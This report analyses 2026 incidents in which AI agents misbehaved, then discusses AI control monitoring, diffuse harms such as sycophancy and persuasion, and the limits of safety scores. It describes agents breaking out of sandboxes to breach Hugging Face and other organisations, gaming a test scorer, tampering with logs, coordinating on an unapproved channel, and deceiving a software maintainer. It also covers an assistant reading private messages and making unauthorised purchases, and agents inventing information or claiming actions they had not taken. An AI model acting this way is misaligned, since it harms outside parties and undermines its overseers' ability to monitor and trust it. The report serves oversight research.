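The largest case began in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. Over a weekend in July, its agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions against Hugging Face and moved through the company's internal infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 16, Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

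Hugging Face lost sole control of some of its systems and had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what had happened. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI says its models also accessed "third-party systems", and it later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13. Each agent was meant to stay isolated in its own sandbox (a closed test environment), but the agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. DeepMind's deliberately pessimistic assumption that hostile copies of a model will all work together now looks more plausible, although at least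 one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, and their motive for breaking into Hugging Face is disputed. Hugging Face's initial account, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, suggested that they were searching its datasets for the answers. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer, the program that marks their work, had been built. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation supports METR's view. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym problem, so they had less need for the answers. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. On either account, they broke in to get a better test result, not to harm the company.

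The evidence has gaps. Of the transcripts the investigators examined, 7% were spoofed, so any account of motive that relies on the agents' own words needs some caution. OpenAI also limited the investigation to that one week in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes, and the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outside investigators could therefore say much less about the two months in which OpenAI might have prevented the attack than about the attack itself.

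METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy still objected that OpenAI had imposed extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for having an independent investigation. The commenter wanted AI companies to give outside investigators the kind of access that the US transport safety board has after a crash.

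### The organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that in six of them, a model used the internet to gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

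Anthropic says it began reading transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It tried to notify the three organisations on July 27 but reached only two. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, so at least one victim went 88 days or more without a warning. Two of the three had not noticed that their systems were compromised, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

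The models had entered live production systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had given them a fictional scenario in which they had to find a secret hidden on another machine, so they may have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside AI testing company that ran the evaluations, had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The misunderstanding doesn't explain why nobody noticed for three months what the models were doing with that connection.

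Agents from Google and Meta also broke their limits in tests run by Irregular, so cases involving three developers began on one contractor's systems. Like Anthropic's victims, the Australian government found out late. It learned in September that in June an AI agent had entered a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident from July 25 to 28. It ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the filters that normally block misuse, took the other two in a single run.

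In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer rejected it, according to Scientific American. The Institute called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Other agents sent people malicious files, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools, or left behind accounts that later agents could reuse.

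All the attempts failed, and the Institute knows of no resulting harm, according to passages of its technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The Institute is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The maintainer lost some time and was the target of a deception, which a count of successful attacks would miss.

Agents went out of bounds in 8% of the Institute's runs, whereas Anthropic found a breach in about one run in 23,500. The two figures aren't comparable because the Institute included failed attempts and had deliberately given its agents internet access, while Anthropic counted successful breaches across a much larger and more varied set of tests. Neither figure measures how often an agent in ordinary use would attack somebody.

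An immediate public warning about Mythos 5 might have reached the Institute in time to help. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations two days before the Institute's incident began, but published its findings on July 30, two days after the incident ended.

### Muse and private messages on Signal

Meta launched Muse, an agent that handles errands such as shopping, bookings and email, in September 2026. It had more than 10 million downloads by November 18, when Reuters published an investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she didn't recall giving it access to other apps. Reuters tried to reproduce this with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. Muse read Signal messages on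 an Android phone and an Apple laptop when they asked it to, using broad permissions from its initial setup, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. An iPhone blocked the same request.

In the tests, Muse read Signal messages that the device had already decrypted for its owner. The tests didn't show that Muse had broken Signal's encryption, as IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out.

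Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Meta and the employee could both be right, because a person can approve access to notifications during setup without realising that it includes a sister's private messages. The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so their results show that it could, but not how often it does so unasked.

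Other employees reported receiving bank balances that weren't theirs and messages that seemed to belong to other people's conversations. Meta said that many of these were hallucinations (information the model made up) and that it had already fixed the problem. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real. If they were, other people's financial information was exposed, but either way the users received information they couldn't trust.

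Some Meta employees lost money. According to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, one said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, and another said it had enrolled his dog in an insurance plan costing $888 a month instead of $200. Meta's staff use different versions of Muse than the public does, so we can't tell from their complaints how common such errors are among ordinary users.

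The sister is the hardest case for an account of harm to users, because she was a third party who may never have installed Muse. Her privacy depended on settings on somebody else's phone. Whittaker (2026), Signal's president, writes in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that such access endangers everyone in a conversation. On November 20 she announced that the app would by default block screenshots on iPhones and block AI assistants that try to read its screen on Android. She called the remedy incomplete. It doesn't cover every way an agent could reach messages, and Signal couldn't offer it on Apple's computers. A user can also switch it off, which exposes their contacts too.

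The table compares four of the cases.

| Case | Developer | People or organisations affected | Known harm | When they found out | What remains disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face and some other outside services | Intrusion into internal systems, and the work of investigating it | Hugging Face caught the attack itself; OpenAI came forward on July 21 | The agents' motive; what OpenAI could have caught from May onwards |
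| Breaches during tests by Irregular, from April | Anthropic | Three organisations | Unauthorised access to live systems | Anthropic sent notices on July 27 and reached two of the three | Why nobody noticed for three months |
| UK AISI's tests, July 25–28 | Anthropic (17 actions) and OpenAI (2) | A software maintainer and other people and organisations | Attempted deception and attacks; no known damage | The maintainer rejected the code at the time | Whether the model knew its targets were real |
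| Muse, reported in November | Meta | Users and the people who write to them | Loss of privacy; money, in some employees' reports | One user found out when Muse mentioned her sister's message | Whether the bank details were real; how often this happens to the public |

### The forecast that hacking would be easy to catch

Greenblatt's 2025 ranking put the hacking of outside parties last because he thought reasonable monitoring would catch it. The Anthropic case supports his view that monitoring can do so. Staff found three months of unnoticed breaches about a day after they began reading the transcripts. UK AISI contained its incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. OpenAI's agents made more effort to interfere with the records, but they still left warning signs for weeks.

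His forecast also depended on somebody looking. OpenAI failed to look, and Anthropic didn't until another company's accident prompted it to. Anthropic ran the models in its tests without the monitoring and filters it applies to its public products. Developers remove such safeguards to find out how capable a model is, so tests of hacking ability combine the most dangerous behaviour with some of the weakest supervision.

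Reading a small random sample of transcripts would probably have missed all six breaches. If Anthropic had picked 1% of its 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one breach would have been 1 − 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or about 6%. For an even chance, it would have had to read about 11% of them, more than 15,000 transcripts. A single run can be enough to break into a company, so a developer would need to check every run automatically and have people review the ones that are flagged.

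The known cases may also make detection look easier than it is, because they include only breaches that someone caught. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations. Such logs would give a better idea of how many breaches monitoring misses, particularly if companies also searched their old transcripts, as Anthropic did.

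The ranking has no category for victims of ordinary break-ins, and most of the 2026 cases are too small even for its last category. None of this shows that its threats are in the wrong order, since guessing a small company's password adds very little to existential risk.

The Hugging Face case belongs at both ends of the list. The unapproved message board, the attempts to alter logs and the intrusion into OpenAI's research infrastructure all violated the developer's internal security, the cluster that Greenblatt considered most urgent. The break-in at Hugging Face was a side effect. If OpenAI had enforced its internal rules, it would probably have protected Hugging Face too, even without listing harm to Hugging Face as something to prevent.

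### Victims outside, safeguards inside

In every one of these cases, somebody other than the developer bore much of the harm, which critics of the boundary can cite against it. Anthropic ran its evaluations on machines that had no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data, but three unrelated organisations had no such protection. Anthropic didn't intend this, because it believed the environment had no internet connection. But if it had listed "the agent touches a system outside the test" as a forbidden outcome and checked every run for it, it would probably have found the mistake in April.

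A defender of the boundary can reply that the attacks came from test systems run by developers, a contractor and a government institute, and that these organisations were best placed to stop them. Hugging Face could contain the intrusion into its systems, but it couldn't tell who was behind it or shut the agents down. Two of Anthropic's three victims didn't know about the attacks. Organisations with weak passwords are unlikely to run control evaluations of their own. The tester knows which machines belong to the exercise and can pause a run as soon as an agent contacts any other machine. Pausing a test causes little disruption, because no customer is waiting for the result.

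UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so it would have needed a further safeguard. It could have held messages to strangers and code submissions until a person approved them, as control research recommends for concentrated failures.

I find the defender right about where the safeguards should have been and the critic right about whose harm they should have covered.

The two positions are compatible for the summer's cases, because a developer can set out to protect strangers too without changing where it monitors its agents.

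Muse is harder to fit into this picture because it was a finished product on people's own devices and, by Meta's account, was using permissions they had granted. A monitor looking for a hostile agent might have had nothing to flag. Meta could still have told Muse to leave encrypted messages alone unless the user asked for them by name. But the protections that worked, or that followed the reports, came from other companies. The iPhone blocked the request, Signal changed its app, and Apple released an update that closed the route on its laptops, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). Whittaker wants operating systems to let any app declare itself off-limits to AI agents, which would protect the sister whatever permissions the phone's owner had granted.

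Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued against industry-wide safety standards, saying that companies already have reason to build safe products because they want to earn consumers' trust and avoid legal risk. That reasoning applies better to the employee with the unwanted Airbnb booking than to her colleague's sister. A customer who loses money can complain or delete the app, but someone who only writes to a customer may never learn that an agent has read the message.

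## Whether harm spread over many people can be treated as a control failure

Some harms have no single victim and don't come from a single act. For example, a chatbot may side with its users slightly too often, or a court may receive more claims than its staff can read. Control research has methods for failures that build up over many actions. These methods seem suited to such harms too, partly because people call both the failures and the harms "diffuse".

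### Two meanings of "diffuse"

A failure is diffuse if it requires many actions by the model, and a harm is diffuse if it is spread thinly over many people. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Heavy harm in one place | Thin harm to many people |
|---|---|---|
| **A few actions are enough** | An agent empties one company's bank account | An agent changes one price setting and overcharges a million customers by £1 each |
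| **Many actions are needed** | Research sabotage | Slow manipulation of the public, flattery of users, emotional dependence, overloaded public services |

Research sabotage requires many small errors, but they all damage one company's safety work, and the catastrophe that might follow would seriously harm the people it affected. Manipulation is similar if it targets only a few people, such as the analysts at one intelligence agency.

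Four of the five harms share a cell, but only manipulation requires the model to pursue an aim, which could be its own or a person's. A model flatters because people reward it for agreeing with them. Models can overload a public office even when each does exactly what an honest user asked. Redwood Research's ranking includes only two of the five harms, sabotage and manipulation.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

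The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary people. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 without the limits and 12 with them.

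In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

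One conversation of about 14 minutes can have a small persuasive effect that lasts for months, at least among paid volunteers. These experiments didn't test daily conversations over a year, so we can't tell from them whether such effects add up or wear off. Because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, the results show what a hostile model or a paid campaign could do, which is the kind of evidence evaluators look for in a control evaluation. They don't show that ordinary chatbots push their users towards any particular view.

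It is also unclear how much more persuasive a model becomes by tailoring its arguments to the listener. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found messages significantly more persuasive when they matched a person's psychological profile, and another that found only small effects.

### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models said that about half of them were not.

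The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI set up to flatter them or not. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Afterwards, its users rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than users of the other version did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other experiment, where people only read about an invented quarrel, the effects were two to three times as large.

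People also rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains models on users' approval will therefore tend to get more flattery. This happened to OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after widespread reports that the model had become too agreeable.

The experiment measured what people intended to do right after one chat. It did not check whether they later apologised, and the models it tested are now at least a year old. It is still good evidence for a harm that falls partly on someone outside the conversation, the person who would have received the apology.

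### Emotional dependence

The evidence on dependence is more mixed. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations to make it friendlier or more distant by set amounts. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

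The friendly versions made people 6 points sadder out of 100 when conversations ended than the distant versions did, and made them feel 10 points more understood by the AI. But people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones at the first session, and only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People were enjoying the friendly AI less while becoming more attached to it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues compare to the early stages of dependence on other habits.

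In the trial, four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. Letting the model remember earlier chats did not make it more appealing, and making it friendlier did not make it more helpful. The trial supports a claim about attachment better than one about damage, because a little sadness at the end of a chat is not an injury.

A smaller trial complicates the comparison with addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, or a serious one in a few vulnerable users. But it shows why a trial should compare the chatbot with another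 activity, since a researcher who had followed only the chatbot users might have reported a habit and blamed the AI.

### Overloaded public services

Großmann's example of offices overwhelmed by AI-written submissions draws on *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which argues that public institutions have relied on the effort of writing a submission to limit demand. AI removes most of the work of writing submissions but not of reading them, and the law often requires agencies to process everything they receive. Each sender gains by submitting more, and everyone then waits longer.

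Their position paper contains no experiment. In its clearest real case, which did not involve AI, activists sent local election offices in the United States so many records requests after the 2020 election that Maricopa County had to move staff away from running elections.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) provide better evidence in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They searched 12 countries for public services under strain and counted a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for a change in demand. Of 2,288 services, 84 qualified. In Germany, for example, some social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and blamed AI-written claims for most of the increase. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of the cases, people had used AI to write text with little effort and done the rest themselves.

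These cases can't show how much of the extra demand AI caused, as Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the increases they report began before ChatGPT came out. Officials may also blame AI for growth that has other causes, or miss AI use where a form leaves no room for long letters. The effects so far are moderate, and past surges suggest that governments can stop most of them with fees, limits or in-person appointments.

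Those remedies may do more harm than the flood, because they discourage poor people and those who find official procedures difficult. Governments had already added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. A person who gives up on a valid claim because of a new fee suffers a real loss, but no chatbot's records would show it.

### Why reading one conversation is not enough

The developers needed only to read the transcripts to find evidence of the 2026 break-ins, but a reviewer could read every transcript and still miss harm spread over many people.

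Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her brother and the model says she was right to be angry. She may well have been, and a reviewer can't tell from that one answer, because the reviewer has only her side of the story, just as the model did. The fault becomes visible in the rate at which the model sides with users. If it tells 90% of them that they were right, it must be wrong about many of them, since they can't all have behaved better than the people they quarrelled with.

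The damage may also happen later or to somebody else, which is why the log doesn't include her brother's missing apology or the queue at the court. A transcript can't show what would have happened without the AI, so all the experiments above needed a comparison group.

Users' reports are also unreliable evidence of harm. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense of having been lied to. People tend to like being flattered, so flattery would go undetected in complaints and star ratings or even register as a success.

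*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find harm spread over many people in real use. Two of the researchers were at Anthropic. The study used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to leave users with false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or actions that didn't reflect their values. The most common severe form, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

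In some conversations, the model confirmed people's beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, over 50 or more exchanges. A few users later said they regretted sending them. But privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they generally measured the potential for harm and could not follow people afterwards. Their low figure doesn't rule out a slight effect on almost everyone, because a slight effect would not make any one conversation look severe.

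They also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The increase might come from the models or from a change in which users leave ratings, and there is no comparison group to show which.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model makes people less likely to mend a quarrel. It randomly gives half of a group of users the old model and the other half the new one. A week later, it asks whether they have apologised, and 51% of those with the old model say yes, compared with 50% of those with the new one.

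To detect a difference between two rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). Telling 51% from 50% therefore takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,000 conversations in each group.

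The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small effect takes many more conversations. A ten-point difference, 60% against 50%, needs fewer than 400 conversations per group, while a half-point difference needs about 157,000. Differences in rare outcomes are even harder to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 1.1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000 takes about 1.6 million conversations per group.

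The formula also requires the conversations to be independent. If each user contributes ten, and conversations from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the developer must multiply the total by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, which brings it to about 110,000 per group. Counting only one conversation per user avoids this increase.

A large developer can collect 78,000 conversations for one comparison, which no clinic or university could easily do. The 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed would be enough for 19 such comparisons. The developer's difficulty is deciding what to compare the model with and what to count.

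The choice of baseline can change the answer. A new model may flatter less than the one before it and still flatter far more than a friend would. If the developer compares each version only with the last, a loss of half a point per release could pass every test and still add up to five points over ten releases. To detect this, the developer would need a fixed baseline, such as an old version or a group of people who don't use the product.

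The choice of outcome matters just as much. Thumbs-up ratings are easy to collect but would favour the flattering model. Apologies are closer to what matters, but the developer has to ask people about them, and some won't answer. The developer also has to choose the outcome before looking at the results. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real change in any outcome, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

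Finally, somebody has to decide how large a difference is worth acting on. Among ten million people who ask about a quarrel, even a one percentage point drop in the share who apologize means 100,000 fewer apologies, though some of those would not have been owed.

### The argument for reusing control's tools

Reviewers could check samples of conversations for flattery, much as control researchers propose to check for sabotaged work. Redwood Research expects that safeguards designed for concentrated failures can often be adapted for diffuse ones. Redwood is referring to failures by a misaligned model, but sampling conversations and comparing how often a behavior occurs doesn't require knowing its cause.

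Control's practice of testing a safeguard against a model built to defeat it could be even more useful. Developers might measure flattery every month and find none because their measure is bad. A red team could check this by building a model that flatters by a known amount, mixing it into the sample, and seeing whether the monitor detects it. Kirk and colleagues have already built five such models for their experiments, spanning a scale from −1 to +1 on which the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. A developer could test how far along that scale a model has to move before the developer's monitoring detects the change.

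A monitor could also count signs of flattery in the text of thousands of conversations. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers mentioned the other person in a conflict less often and included less about that person's point of view. If a hostile model had information about the count, it might mention the other person and still flatter the user, so it would help to involve people who are used to assuming that a model will try to beat the test.

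Such a test could support a claim as definite as one about stolen weights. For example, a developer might say that no release reduces the share of users who reconcile after a quarrel by more than one percentage point against a fixed baseline. Outsiders could dispute the choice of outcome, but they would know what the developer had tested.

### Why the comparison with control may fail

A control evaluation tests what a model could do if it tried. Any capable chatbot can flatter if someone trains it to, so every model would fail a control evaluation for flattery and the developer would learn nothing. The developer needs to know how much the model flatters in ordinary use. The red team in the example above tests the monitor, but it can't measure how the real model behaves.

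The missing intent may also leave investigators without a baseline. Redwood Research defines bad behaviour in a diffuse failure as behaviour that differs from what the model would have done if it weren't misaligned. In principle, investigators can therefore compare sabotaged research with the better work the same model could have done honestly. They may have no such comparison for a flattering model, because it has no hidden aim and would go on flattering even if they proved that it wasn't scheming.

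Großmann warns against calling the flattery misaligned just because it does harm. If people infer misalignment from bad results, they can explain any failure that way, and no test could disprove the claim. He draws a comparison with negligence law, where a court asks what somebody could have known at the time. By that standard, a developer has to name the harmful outcomes in advance.

People may disagree about which outcomes are harmful. Almost nobody outside a company wants its model to steal its own weights, but users may like an AI companion that makes them a little sad to log off. Sharma and colleagues don't consider it harmful in itself to defer to an AI or to lose a skill that a person can do without, such as navigating by the stars. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed if its claims are true. A court may object to a flood of AI-assisted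 appeals, one of which may be the first that a disabled claimant has been able to write.

People tend to disagree most about whether an outcome is harmful when its effect on each person is small. Few would defend a chatbot that confirms a frightened user's belief in a conspiracy against him. It is much harder to say whether a population that apologises 1% less often is worse off. A developer could start with the outcomes that nearly everyone condemns, but those are mostly severe harms to a few people, so the developer would have to leave harms spread over many people until later.

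These objections are stronger for some harms than for others. Slow manipulation by a scheming model involves an adversary pursuing a goal, so control's methods fit it even when the harm to each person is small. Control's sampling methods and monitor tests also apply to flattery and dependence, but assuming a hostile model adds little there beyond a check on whether a model could cheat the measure. Ordinary product trials with a comparison group would provide most of the evidence on those two harms.

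Overloaded services are the hardest harm to treat as a control failure. A single developer can notice an account that drafts thousands of objections in a day. But it has no good reason to stop a million people who each send one, and refusing to help them would take away something useful. The developer also can't see the service's queue, which may contain text from every company's models. Even a court that counts its own cases can't tell how many of them AI produced.

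Developers could supply that figure. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help dealing with government, so at least one company's traffic can be sorted this way. Monthly counts of drafted claims, by country and type of service, would give courts some warning and help researchers work out how much of the increase AI had caused.

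## What safety and usefulness scores do not measure

Control researchers usually sum up an evaluation in two numbers, so counts of harm across a whole population would give them a new kind of evidence. The safety score is how often the safeguards prevent the forbidden outcome in runs that a red team stages on the assumption that the model is hostile. The usefulness score comes from separate, ordinary runs and is how well the model still does legitimate tasks with the safeguards on.

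The safety score measures whether the model could do a particular harmful thing if it tried, and the usefulness score measures how much work people can still get done with it. A company needs both scores, because it could get a perfect safety score by blocking everything the model does. The scores trade off because no safeguard can perfectly distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, so a stricter one stops more of both.

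Suppose a company's safeguards prevent the forbidden outcome in 990 of 1,000 hostile runs and let the model complete 900 of 1,000 ordinary tasks. A stricter setting would change these figures to 995 and 850. Let *h* be the share of real tasks in which the model attempts the forbidden outcome, *D* the damage if it succeeds and *v* the value of a completed task. Per task, the stricter setting prevents 0.005*hD* of damage and loses 0.05(1 − *h*)*v* of work, so it is worth having only if

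*D* ÷ *v* > 10(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*

If the model makes an attempt in one task in 10,000, the forbidden outcome has to be about 100,000 times as bad as a completed task is good. Neither score includes how often the model makes an attempt (*h*) or how bad the forbidden outcome is (*D*). Control researchers have a good reason to leave out *h*, since a scheming model could behave well for months while it waits for a good opportunity, but they have less reason to leave out *D*.

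### Two systems with the same scores

An online shop is choosing between two AI agents that answer customers' emails and issue refunds. Neither agent is allowed to send a payment to an unapproved account. Each avoids doing so in 990 of 1,000 hostile runs and completes 900 of 1,000 ordinary tasks, so both score 99% for safety and 90% for usefulness.

In one system, 45 of the 900 completed tasks expose a customer's data, for instance because a reply includes somebody else's address. The evaluators still count these tasks as completed because the customer got an answer. The safety score doesn't change because the exposures happened in ordinary runs and involved no unapproved payment. If the evaluators counted only tasks completed without an exposure, this system's usefulness score would fall to 85.5% and the other system's would stay at 90%. At 2,000 emails a day, the first system would expose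 customers' data about 90 times daily.

Real tests have the same weakness. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three models as customer service agents for an airline and a retailer, on a widely used test that gives credit for reaching the right end result. It then checked whether the agent had broken the company's rules, made up information, claimed to have done things it hadn't, or ignored what the customer wanted. Depending on the model and the task, 27% to 78% of the successes had at least one of these faults. Mistral-Large-3, for example, invented prices and confirmation numbers. On the retail tasks, it succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but less often when only faultless successes counted (16% against 27%).

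None of the models exposed personal data in these tests. GPT-5 judged most of the faults, including its own. But Cao and colleagues read all 131 faulty successes on the airline tasks and agreed with it on at least 93% of each model's cases. Their method treats every fault as equally bad, so misquoting a rule counts as much as giving a forbidden refund.

If 200 of the shop's 1,000 ordinary tasks are in Portuguese, and all 100 uncompleted tasks are among them, the agent completes half of the Portuguese tasks and all of the others. Its average is 90%, the same as if it failed one task in ten regardless of language. A smaller group would affect the average even less. If Portuguese speakers sent only 2% of the emails, the agent could fail all of them and still score 98%.

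The ten failures in the hostile runs could also be concentrated in one strategy. If each came from a different strategy that rarely works, 1% may be a fair estimate of a hostile model's chance of success. But if the red team tried one strategy ten times and it worked every time, a hostile model that discovered it would have a reliable way to steal.

### Six things the scores leave out

A report that gives only the two scores does not record:

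- who suffers the harm, since an unapproved payment might cost the shop, its bank or a customer
- how bad it is, since a loss of £5 and a loss of £5 million both count as one failure
- the side effects of successful tasks, such as the exposed addresses
- how the failures fall among users, languages and the red team's strategies
- harm when no model is hostile, such as a confidently wrong answer about whether a product contains nuts
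- the cost of false alarms, such as staff time and delayed refunds.

Other safety tests also rarely measure the severity of harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those came with a principled justification for their scale. One researcher classified the benchmarks and another checked the results, so Yu and colleagues call the counts indicative. Most of these benchmarks are not control evaluations, but a control evaluation's safety score is also a pass rate.

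Pass rates also don't measure how many people encounter the problem. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so the estimated exposure was about six times as high, at roughly 7 requests in 100,000 compared with 1 for self-harm.

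The number of users can matter even more. In scenarios about suicide attempts by American teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great as that from Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. They intend this as a rough guide to priorities, not a count of people harmed.

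Dobbe, arguing from system safety, also doubts that such calculations suit AI. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear and aviation engineers also treat these estimates as incomplete, and use them to compare orders of magnitude. Their reply is convincing for the exposed addresses, which the shop can count, but much less so for a scheming model, because nobody knows how often it would act.

### When a score supports the word "safe"

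Researchers who study measurement use the word "construct" for an idea, such as safety, that they cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct.

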